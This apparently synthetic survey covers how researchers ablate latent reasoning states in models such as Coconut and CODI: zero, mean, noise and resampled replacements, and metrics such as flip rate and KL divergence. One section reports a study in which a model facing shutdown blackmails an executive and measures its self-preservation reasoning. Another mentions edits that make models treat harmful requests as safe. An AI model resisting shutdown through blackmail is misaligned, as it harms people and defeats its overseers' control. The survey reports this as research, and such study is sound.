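# Zero, mean, noise and resampled replacements for ablating a latent reasoning state

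## What a latent reasoning state is and how it is ablated

A latent reasoning model is a language model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors, which it feeds back into itself as input, instead of in written words. To test whether one of these vectors matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they overwrite it with another value and compare the model's answers with and without the change. The choice of replacement value can change the result.

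### From hidden states back to inputs

An ordinary language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token to a vector, called the token's input embedding, by looking it up in a table. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and a mechanism in each layer called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The top layer's output at each position is called the last hidden state. The model uses this vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and takes that token's embedding as its next input. A model that reasons by chain of thought writes out its intermediate steps this way before it answers.

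Coconut, a design that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, leaves out the picking. During latent reasoning the last hidden state at one position becomes the input embedding at the next. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $h_i$ the last hidden state at position $i$, the inputs run

$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, h_{i+2}, \dots$$

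Each vector that the model passes on like this is a latent state, which Hao and colleagues call a continuous thought. It has already gone through the model's final normalization layer, which limits its magnitude. Special markers come before and after the latent states, and the number of latent states is constant, with six on GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Training starts from written reasoning and replaces the written steps in stages, using two latent states for each step on GSM8k. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it doesn't specify what a latent state should contain. With the small model GPT-2 as its base, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8k, compared with 16.5% for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly and 42.9% for one that writes out its reasoning.

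*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same loop but trains the model differently. One model learns two tasks together. As teacher it writes out the reasoning, and as student it produces six latent states and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden activations toward the teacher's only at the token just before the answer. CODI also passes each hidden state through a projection, made up of a two-layer perceptron (a small neural network) and layer normalization, before using it as the next input. The projection adds little accuracy (43.7% on GSM8k with it and 42.5% without), but it matters when overwriting a state.

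Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, cover both designs with one pair of equations:

$$h_t = F\big(E(x), e_{1:t}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $F$ is the transformer (read at its last position), $E(x)$ is the embedded question, and $e_{1:t}$ are the latent inputs so far. In Coconut, $g$ is the identity, so the hidden state and the next input are the same vector. In CODI, $g$ is the projection, and a researcher can replace the vector before or after it. A zero vector inserted before the projection reaches the transformer as $g(0)$, a fixed vector that may not be zero, so zeroing the state before the projection and zeroing it after can be different experiments.

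### Overwriting one step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give the ablation its standard form. They treat the latent states as variables in a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from earlier ones. Leaving out the terms for randomness, the equations are

$$H_t = f_t(H_{<t}, x), \qquad Y = g_{\text{out}}(H_{1:T}, x)$$

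for $T$ latent steps and an answer $Y$. The ablation is then $\mathrm{do}(h_t \leftarrow \tilde h_t)$, in the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality: set the state at step $t$ to the replacement $\tilde h_t$, whatever its own equation would have produced.

To ablate the third of six latent states, the researcher lets the model compute the first two as usual, then replaces the third with $\tilde h_3$. The model computes the fourth, fifth and sixth states from the altered sequence with its ordinary weights, then decodes an answer. The researcher compares this run with the native run, in which the model keeps all its own states. Coconut and CODI are deterministic when they always pick the most likely token, so any difference between the two runs comes from the replacement. When a model samples, Li and colleagues hold the randomness fixed across both runs.

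The replacement changes only the input at one position. Attention in the layers above still brings in information from the question and the earlier latent states, and later latent states can also draw on this information. A small effect may therefore mean that the state held nothing important, or that the model used the question to recompute what the state held.

Intervening inside the layers closes some of these routes. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small CODI model on modular arithmetic. They overwrote its residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to, at one layer and position at a time. Overwriting a latent position's activations at every layer goes further, because everything later positions can read from it then comes from the replacement. That position can no longer rebuild anything from the question,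 although later latent positions still can.

A researcher can also overwrite step $t$ while freezing the later states at their native values. Those values were computed from the original step $t$, so they still include its contribution. Freezing therefore measures only the direct path from step $t$ to the answer, whereas recomputing the later states measures the direct and indirect paths together. A step that only prepares the next step would look useless under freezing.

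Overwriting the entire sequence removes the distinction. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *CALR* with visual latent reasoners, whose latent states are compressed image features of a written derivation. They let the model generate all its latent states from the question, then swap out the full set before it answers. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, likewise transplant a full sequence from one problem into another.

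In slot deletion, the researcher removes the latent positions instead of replacing their contents, as in the tests by Aswal and colleagues. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, insert the closing marker early, after zero to five of the usual six latent states. Inserting it after zero states deletes the whole latent sequence, and inserting it later shortens the sequence. Deletion removes the states' content, but also the extra passes through the network and the positions that the answer tokens could have attended to, whereas replacing the states with zeros keeps those passes and positions.

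### The replacements

Li and colleagues compare most of the replacements in use: zero, two kinds of mean, and Gaussian noise added to the native state or to either mean. Pure noise comes from work on models that reason about images. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) fills the latent slots with standard Gaussian noise, while *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) fits the noise to the mean and standard deviation of the native states. Wei and colleagues use random states that match the native ones only in length.

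| Replacement | Formula for $\tilde h_t$ | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing |
| Global mean | $\mu$ | a reference set of inputs |
| Step mean | $\mu_t$ | a reference set of inputs |
| Added noise | $h_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | a noise scale |
| Noise around a mean | $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ or $\mu_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | a reference set and a noise scale |
| Pure noise, standard | $\epsilon$ | nothing |
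| Pure noise, matched | $m + s\,\epsilon$ | the mean and spread of native states |
| State from another input (resampling) | $h_t(x')$, with $x' \neq x$ | a donor input |

The global mean $\mu$ averages latent states over all reference inputs and all steps, and the step mean $\mu_t$ averages only those at step $t$. The vector $\epsilon$ holds independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is a scale the researcher chooses. In matched noise, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation measured on native states. Its formula has the same form as noise around a mean, but the spread is measured from data instead of chosen. In resampling, the donor $x'$ is another input that supplies the replacement latent state, normally from the same step.

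Adding noise is the only method that keeps the problem's own state, so at a small $\sigma$ most of the information may remain. Zero and mean replacements each put the same vector into every problem. Only resampling guarantees a reachable state, meaning one that the model produces on at least one real input. The other methods may give off-distribution states, unlike those that occur when the model runs normally. Written reasoning can be changed by editing a sentence, but a hidden vector has no equally obvious alternative, which is why there are so many different methods.

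### Measuring the effect

The simplest effect size is the accuracy drop, which is native accuracy minus accuracy under the ablation. When the replacement is random, Wei and colleagues average over draws. The drop cannot exceed the native accuracy, so if a GPT-2 Coconut starts at 34.1%, its accuracy can drop by at most 34.1 points.

Flip rate is the share of problems whose final answer changes:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde y_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

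where $y_i$ is the model's native answer to problem $i$, right or wrong, and $\tilde y_i^{(t)}$ its answer after an overwrite at step $t$. Changes from wrong to right count as much as changes from right to wrong, and so do changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 problems. An ablation spoils 50 correct answers, repairs 50 wrong ones, and turns another 60 wrong answers into different wrong answers. Accuracy has not moved, and the flip rate is 16%. A high flip rate shows that the answers are sensitive to the overwrite, which is a weaker claim than that the native state was helping. Wei and colleagues report the complement, the share of answers that stay the same.

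Both measures miss changes that fall short of altering the answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, picks these up. Li and colleagues feed the correct answer to the model token by token, in the native run and in the ablated run, and average the divergence over the answer's $L$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{native}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{ablated}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\big)$$

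The value is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities and increases as the probabilities diverge. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an ablation raised or lowered the chance of the correct answer. Chang and colleagues instead report the change in the log-probability of the target answer, which can be positive or negative.

Aswal and colleagues use KL divergence to score how well a pasted activation restores a model's original output. They run the model on a different prompt, paste in an activation from the original run, and measure how far the output diverges from the original with and without the paste. The score is one minus the ratio of the first divergence to the second. A score of 1 means the paste fully restored the original output, and a score of 0 means it left the divergence unchanged.

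The most demanding measure is how often the model switches to an answer the researcher predicted beforehand. It requires a donor whose state should carry a known value. For example, in Liang and Pan's arithmetic task, the model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, all modulo 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 16. For 2, 3 and 5, the intermediate value is 7 and the answer is 36. If the latent state carries the intermediate value and the model uses it, replacing the first problem's state with the second's should change the answer from 16 to 36. Merely damaging the state would seldom produce 36. On a yes-or-no task the measure loses this advantage, because there is only one other answer to switch to.

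### Three questions

An ablation can be used to find out whether the model needs something in the slot, whether it needs content from the current problem there, or what that content is. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Wei and colleagues therefore separate interventions that disrupt the latent interface (deletion, and random states of native length) from those that keep the interface working but change its content (another problem's states, or one fixed sequence for every problem).

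A model can depend on the slot and be indifferent to the content. In Wei and colleagues' notation such a model satisfies

$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x, z')$$

for every question $x$ and every pair of reachable latent sequences $z$ and $z'$. It may still fail when the slots are missing or full of noise, because training has always put something of a certain kind there; Wei and colleagues found a visual reasoner that behaves in just this way. A large effect from deletion or noise is therefore poor evidence that the latent states carry reasoning about the problem at hand.

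A small effect from deletion suggests that the model can do without its latent states, but it may still use them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues point out that a network often has several circuits that can compute the same answer. A model whose accuracy survives deletion may therefore have fallen back on another circuit.

If substituting another problem's states spoils the answer, the content of the states matters, but that content could be an intermediate result or something cruder, such as the rough size of the numbers involved. One way to find out is to decode the states. Wei and colleagues use a fixed decoder that never receives the question, and check whether the resulting text is a valid derivation. But the model may not use the content that can be decoded. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with fixed learned tokens in place of the feedback loop, and correct intermediate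 results were readable at its thought positions more often than in CODI. It is better evidence if the substitution switches the model's answer to a predicted one, because the same experiment then tests both what the content is and whether the model uses it.

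## Why hidden vectors lack the ready alternatives that text offers

Suppose a model writes "3 + 5 = 8" on the way to its answer. To test whether the answer depends on this line, a researcher can change the 8 to a 9 and let the model continue. The researcher can also delete the line and have the model write it again, which may produce something different if the model samples its tokens. Both replacements are ordinary text, so anyone can read what has changed. A latent state doesn't directly allow either method, so choosing a replacement for it is much harder.

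### Interventions on written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced many of the interventions that researchers now use on text. They sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, then altered the chains.

The simplest alteration is truncation, which means cutting the chain of reasoning after some sentence and having the model answer immediately. The written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

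A second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population with at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. By reading the edits, Lanham and colleagues could estimate that at least 80% were plausible mistakes.

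For paraphrase, another model reworded the opening sentences without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden information. For filler, strings of "..." replaced the whole chain. Accuracy did not improve, and it fell slightly on two benchmarks, possibly because long runs of dots are unlike anything in the training data. The choice of replacement therefore matters in text too, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." instead because earlier evidence suggested that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

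Edits like these can have large effects. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning about camera images and then choose an action. Replacing that reasoning with an incorrect trace cut the navigation F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.14% to 11.84%.

Some of these interventions carry over to latent states. Truncation resembles inserting the closing marker early, and filler resembles writing one fixed vector into every slot. To insert a mistake, the researcher must find a state that carries the wrong value, for example by taking one from another problem with that intermediate value. Paraphrase has no known counterpart because nobody knows which other vectors would mean the same thing.

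Having the model write a sentence again is the method of Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*. (Work on text uses "resampling" in this sense, with no donor involved.) Their main test case was a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down, and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each sentence $S_i$ in the model's reasoning they generated 100 new continuations from that point. They kept those whose new sentence $T_i$ differed in meaning from the original, and compared how the runs ended:

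$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the outcome (blackmail, a professional appeal, acceptance and so on) with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the outcome after resampling.

After an intervention removes an idea, a model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues counted how many interventions it took before an idea stopped reappearing, and computed a stricter importance score from runs in which it never reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions and scored close to zero (0.001 to 0.003). A latent reasoning model can likewise rebuild overwritten content in a later state, but researchers have no comparable way to detect this.

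### What a latent state lacks

Each position in a text holds one token from a finite vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2), so a researcher can list every legal value. A latent state in GPT-2 is a vector of 768 real numbers, and no list of legal combinations exists. The table of token embeddings doesn't supply one. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) plotted Coconut states from LLaMA 3 8B together with the model's token embeddings, reduced to three dimensions, and the states lay far from the embeddings. A projection of this kind cannot increase distances, so the gap exists in the full space as well. Replacing a latent state with the embedding of "9" would therefore probably give the model an input unlike its usual latent states.

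Researchers usually cannot resample a latent state either. As Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTS*, latent reasoning models compute each state deterministically, so they have no probability distribution over states to sample from. For text, Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from what came before, and off-policy otherwise. Many different sentences may be on-policy at a given point in a text. In a deterministic latent model, the question and the earlier states completely determine the next state, so the only on-policy value is the native state, which is the one the researcher wants to replace. Every other value is, strictly speaking, off-policy, including a state from a donor, which is at best on-policy for a different problem.

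Nor does anyone know in advance how to edit a state so that one fact changes and the rest stay put. The nearest thing is an edit guided by a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off the vector. If a linear probe assigns the concept a probability $P(h) = 1/(1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)})$, the smallest change that brings this probability to a target $P_0$ is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h + b - \operatorname{logit}(P_0)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

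where $\operatorname{logit}(P_0) = \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$. The edit moves the state straight along the probe's own direction $w$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

Zhang and colleagues looked for minimal edits of this kind that would make models treat harmful requests as safe. In LLaMA 3 8B, the edit changed the reply as intended in 50% of cases when they applied it to the hidden vectors of written reasoning, and in 5% when they applied it to Coconut states. The low figure could mean that the Coconut states matter little, or that the model doesn't use the direction the probe found. The second explanation doesn't arise when a researcher changes a written 8 to a 9, because the line then plainly states a different number.

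The effect of an edit depends heavily on its direction. For each latent step, Aswal and colleagues found the directions in which small changes to the state most affect the model's loss, and removed the state's component along them. On arithmetic, this hurt every model they tested, while removing the same number of random directions had no real effect. But knowing that the answer depends on a direction does not tell the researcher whether that direction encodes an operand, a running total or the size of the answer.

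A replacement vector is also harder to check than replacement text. A reader can see that changing "3 + 5 = 8" to "3 + 5 = 9" makes the sum wrong and changes nothing else. To check a modified vector, a researcher needs a decoder or a probe, and either can output a 9 even when the model does not use that value.

### Where the reachable states lie

The reachable states at step $t$ form the set

$$\mathcal R_t = \{\,h_t(x) : x \in \mathcal X\,\}$$

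where $\mathcal X$ contains the inputs that the model might really receive. This set is a small part of the space of all vectors.

Part of the reason is the normalization that a Coconut state has passed through. GPT-2's final layer normalization takes a vector $u$, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$h = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \bar u}{\operatorname{sd}(u)} + \beta$$

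Subtracting $\beta$ from a state and dividing by $\gamma$, entry by entry, always gives a vector with mean zero and length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A vector that fails either condition after this step cannot be a native state for any question.

These two conditions only reduce 768 degrees of freedom to 766. The larger restriction is that one fixed function produces all the states from a narrow range of inputs. Arithmetic word problems differ in their numbers, operations and wording, but there is no reason to expect these differences to move the state equally in all 766 remaining directions. Suppose the states at some step vary along only 50 directions. On average, a random displacement then has 50/768 of its squared length, or 6.5%, along those directions, and the other 93.5% along directions that lead away from any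 state the model produces.

The sequence of states is even more restricted. Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each latent state from the ones before it. On a graph task, where the model has to follow links from one concept to another, copying the previous state worked about as well as any fitted rule for both Coconut and CODI. On arithmetic, the states did change from step to step, and a small neural network predicted them best, though a linear map did almost as well. Neighboring states therefore depend on each other. If we combine six states from six different problems, or replace one of a problem's six states with one from another problem, the model may never produce the resulting sequence, even if it can reach each state individually.

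The sensitive directions described above show which changes to the state affect the answer, not which states the model can reach. A replacement could be far from every reachable state and still leave the answer unchanged if it differs from the native state only in directions that don't affect the later computation.

### Text edits can be unnatural too

Sensible options are sparse in text as well as among vectors. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Text differs in that people know how to find the sensible strings, and the model assigns a probability to any string they propose. Even so, the model may be very unlikely to write a particular sensible sentence at that point.

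Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into model reasoning that was leading towards blackmail. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs. None changed the rate of blackmail much. When the researchers instead let the model generate candidates at that point and picked those with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped blackmail altogether. Using the model's token probabilities to help choose inserted sentences did not make their effects as large.

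Naturalness may explain only part of the difference, since a sentence generated on the spot can also respond to the line before it. For example, the generated sentence "However, that's speculative" casts doubt on the plan the model had just proposed, whereas a generic "But I'm not sure" could refer to anything. Still, sentences from the same model fitted badly in a new context, even though they were "reachable" in the sense that the model had written them. A donor's latent state may have the same problem.

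Mathematics gave a more mixed picture. On problems from the MATH benchmark, handwritten insertions left the nearby reasoning unaffected in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for sentences that the model generated itself. In the blackmail scenario the order was the reverse, 24.5% against 11.4%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. If so, changing 8 to 9 is among the safer off-policy edits. (On a separate 0-to-5 score for the average size of the local effect, the generated sentences came out ahead on MATH too, with 3.84 against 3.49.)

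Readable edits may also have no measurable effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single written step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. Text therefore has the same redundancy problem as latent states, and its advantage over them is a matter of degree. The researcher knows what a replacement step means and can use the model to compute its probability.

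### Latent designs that come closer to text

Some models pass on vectors that have more structure than a raw hidden state. One approach feeds back a weighted average of token embeddings,

$$c = \sum_i p_i\, e_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives it. The legal values are then clear: they are the points of the convex hull, the region that such averages can reach. There is also an obvious edit, which is to move probability from "8" to "9".

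Lv, Wang and colleagues note in *Beyond Tokens* that hidden states typically lie outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, so an average of embeddings loses some of what the hidden state contained. Their method, DyLaR, subtracts this average from the hidden state, turns the remainder into another average of embeddings, and adds the two averages with suitable weights. This recovers more of the hidden state, but the weights need not sum to one, so the vector can leave the convex hull and there is no longer a simple rule for which vectors are legal. With Llama 3.1 8B, DyLaR averaged 54.11% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 50.67% for Soft Thinking, a method that uses plain averages. Some of that gain may come from the fact that DyLaR also switches back to ordinary tokens when the model is confident.

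A model could instead round every latent state to the nearest entry in a learned codebook of, for example, 512 vectors. This would restore a complete list of allowed values, and if the model assigned each entry a probability, a researcher could sample another one for the same question. But training would determine what the entries represent, so a researcher who wanted to change an 8 to a 9 would first have to find out which entries, if any, correspond to those numbers.

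Another option is to add a sampler to a deterministic model. The Gaussian Thought Sampler of Wang and colleagues reads the native state $h_t$ and draws a displacement whose mean and spread depend on it:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_\phi(h_t),\ \operatorname{diag}(\sigma_\phi^2(h_t))\big)$$

Wang and colleagues trained only the sampler and kept the latent reasoning model fixed. For each question in GSM8k, they sampled 32 runs and recorded how much the best one raised the log-odds of the first correct answer token over the deterministic run. With Coconut, the average gain was 1.84 for the learned sampler and 0.34 for plain Gaussian noise.

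This provides a second draw for the same question and a formula for its probability. But the sampler learns from a reward that depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Nothing in its training signal makes its draws resemble states the model produces by itself, so the model may be unable to reach them. The draws would also be biased replacements in an ablation, because a sampler that has learned to push the model toward correct answers will tend to hide the damage caused by losing the native state.

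DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, comes closest to offering what written reasoning offers. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that summarizes its probabilities for all tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, give the formula

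$$S^t = \operatorname{softmax}(\hat\ell^{\,t})\, W_E$$

where $\hat\ell^{\,t}$ holds the model's scores for every token at every position, after temperature scaling, and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. Each row of $S^t$ is a weighted average of embeddings, and the researcher can read the weights directly.

Engels and colleagues tested how much of this information the model needs. At every position they left the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. Performance on their benchmarks stayed at the normal level, as it did when they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03. They warn that an even spread over unlikely tokens is itself off-distribution and might exaggerate the effect of the intervention, but this does not weaken the result, since performance held up anyway. Even here, though, the researcher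 has to choose a replacement for the discarded probabilities. Engels and colleagues mention setting them to zero or using general word frequencies as alternatives.

The tokens that remain are mostly easy to interpret. In responses to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens above the 0.03 threshold matched or resembled the final token at the same position or one nearby, even in the earliest revisions. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the later terms, and then replaced it. Changing that temporary 3 to a 4 would have a clear meaning, much like changing the 8 in "3 + 5 = 8". Engels and colleagues caution that these results depend on how DiffusionGemma was built, and that other latent reasoning models may be much more opaque. Coconut and CODI have no such token weights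 to edit.

### Swapping text and swapping states

Zhang and colleagues applied the same intervention to written reasoning and to latent states. They fine-tuned four models on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and tested them on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark covering 57 subjects. The models used either up to five written reasoning steps or five Coconut latent states. The researchers then shuffled the reasoning among the questions, using one random permutation throughout, so that each question received the text or latent states from another.

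| Model | Reasoning | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after swap (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | written | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Coconut | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | written | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Coconut | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | written | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Coconut | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | written | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 |
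| Falcon 3 7B | Coconut | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut states are placeholders. In their interpretation, the base model reasons directly from the question, and the latent states steer it only weakly, if at all. The pattern holds across four models and fits the low success rate of their probe-guided edits.

The two swaps are probably not equally strong, however. Written reasoning about a multiple-choice question can include an answer, and a model that reads it can copy that answer. If the correct letters are spread evenly over A to D, a model that always copied the answer from the other question's reasoning would be right about 25% of the time and would change its answer about 75% of the time. LLaMA 2 and Falcon come very close to both figures, though random guessing would produce them too. For these models, the text swap may have acted more like inserting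 a new answer just before the end than like disturbing the reasoning. A latent swap could have the same effect only if the latent states carried an answer in a form that the model can copy.

Other differences in the set-up also favored a small effect for the latent states. The Coconut states came from training on logic puzzles and had never been trained to help with exam questions, whereas instruction-tuned models like these can already write out reasoning about an exam question without special training. The prompt for the latent runs instructed the model to give only the answer, with no reasoning. Because the latent runs often ignored the required format, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the chosen option. GPT-4o was given the question as well as the output, so it may have favored the correct option in unclear cases. Swapping latent states between questions also changes very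 little when those states are nearly identical (collapse).

The strict version of the placeholder reading, in which the content of the states makes no difference, does not fit the results well. It predicts that no answers change, but between 7.8% and 23.1% did. GPT-4o's readings may account for a few of these changes. In LLaMA 3, 179 answers changed while accuracy rose by one question, so about as many changes helped as hurt. Falcon had a net loss of 34 correct answers across 231 changes. This loss is hard to attribute to chance, because the net result would typically have stayed within about 15 of zero if each change had been equally likely to help or hurt. The weaker version, in which the states influence the answer but do not largely determine it, fits all four models.

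It is unclear how far this result extends beyond MMLU. When Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's latent states, accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a graph task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. A small effect from the swap, like a small effect from deletion, may also mean only that the model used another circuit instead. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, Chang and colleagues found that transplanting latent sequences from one problem into another moved the answer in the intended direction more reliably than transplanting written reasoning.

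## Replacing the state with zeros or with an average

Since a latent state has no natural alternative, many researchers write the same vector into the slot for every problem, usually zero or an average of native states. Both are easy to compute, but neither leaves the slot empty, because the network still computes with whatever vector is there.

### A zero vector in the first layer

The layers of a Llama-style model have no bias terms, so the path of a zero vector is easy to follow. The first operation is RMS normalization:

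$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert x\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $\gamma$ is a learned scale, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $x = 0$, the result is zero. Attention then multiplies the result by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much weight the first position gives the second, and the value is the content that attention passes on. When $x = 0$, the query, key and value are all zero. Llama rotates queries and keys to mark word order, but rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero.

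Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, works out what standard attention does with such a vector. With a zero query, every score is zero. The position therefore spreads its attention evenly over the $n$ positions it can see (the earlier ones and itself), and the output is the average of their values:

$$y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

The zero state collects an even blend of the question and the earlier latent states, while a native state would normally favor some positions over others. The layer applies a linear map to this blend and adds the result to the position's running vector, which was zero and so now holds only that result. The next normalization scales it up to ordinary length. From the second layer on, the position has a working query, key and value, and can gather information selectively. Its top-layer output becomes the next latent state, so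 the model can start rebuilding the lost content within the same pass.

In the first layer, the zero vector also affects attention at later positions. Its key gives a score of 0, which adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the denominator of their attention weights. If $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the other visible positions, the zero slot takes a share of $1/(Z+1)$, and every other weight is multiplied by $Z/(Z+1)$. The slot's value is zero, so its share adds nothing to the attention output. With 40 other visible positions, the slot takes 2.4% of the attention if their scores are all 0. If their scores are all −5, $Z$ is about 0.27 and the slot takes 79%.

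*ReLIC* (2024), a paper on training embodied agents, describes Softmax One, a variant of attention that adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a position can ignore all the others. This is equivalent to adding a token with a zero key and a zero value. Zeroing a latent state therefore introduces Softmax One into the first layer of a model that never trained with it, while deleting the slot does not. Holding the position at zero in every layer would keep it from passing anything on, but it would also take attention weight in every layer.

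Gong had to redesign the network to make a zero vector behave like an absent token. His version multiplies each token's output and its share of attention by $\lVert h\rVert^2/(\tau + \lVert h\rVert^2)$, which is zero for a zero vector and close to one for long vectors. In a two-block test, changing attention alone was not enough, because the ordinary components around it made the zero vector nonzero.

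### The same zero in GPT-2 and CODI

GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding $p_i$ to every input, so a zero state enters the first layer as $p_i$. Layer normalization then adds its own shift, and the query, key and value each get a bias. None of these terms is likely to be zero, so the position still attends unevenly and passes on a nonzero value. In a native run, the input is the sum of the state and the position embedding. When the state is zero, normalization scales up the position embedding alone, so the slot carries a stronger position signal than it ever did in training.

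In CODI, the result also depends on where the researcher inserts the zero. The projection that Shen and colleagues place between one latent step and the next has the form

$$g(h) = \operatorname{LN}\big(W_2\,\operatorname{GELU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where GELU is a smooth nonlinear function and LN is layer normalization. A zero inserted before the projection comes out as $\operatorname{LN}(W_2\,\operatorname{GELU}(b_1) + b_2)$. The normalization gives this vector about the same length as a projected native state, so the transformer receives a constant of ordinary size. A zero inserted after the projection reaches the transformer as a true zero, and follows the path through Llama or GPT-2 described above.

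Where the zeros are inserted affects comparisons between models. Li and colleagues define the state they overwrite both as the last-layer hidden vector and as the input embedding for the step. These are the same vector in Coconut, but they differ in the CODI runs because the projection was switched on. Zeroing a step generally changed more answers in Coconut than in CODI with the same base model, especially on GSM8K. Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference in robustness between the two designs. But if they inserted the zeros before CODI's projection, part of the gap could exist because the replacement was milder in CODI.

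### Why zero does not mean "no information"

A zero vector does not necessarily represent the absence of content, though zeroing a state is often described as removing it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeat an older objection that the zero point is arbitrary. For example, suppose a linear layer computes $Wh + b$. If we add a constant $c$ to every state and change the bias to $b - Wc$, the layer's output stays the same, but the zero vector now stands for a different state. Bias-free layers don't allow this shift, and zero does have special arithmetic properties there. Even so, training never put a zero vector in a latent slot, so the model had no chance to learn that zero means "nothing computed yet".

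The average native state may also be far from zero. Any latent state can be split into three parts:

$$h_t(x) = \mu + (\mu_t - \mu) + r_t(x)$$

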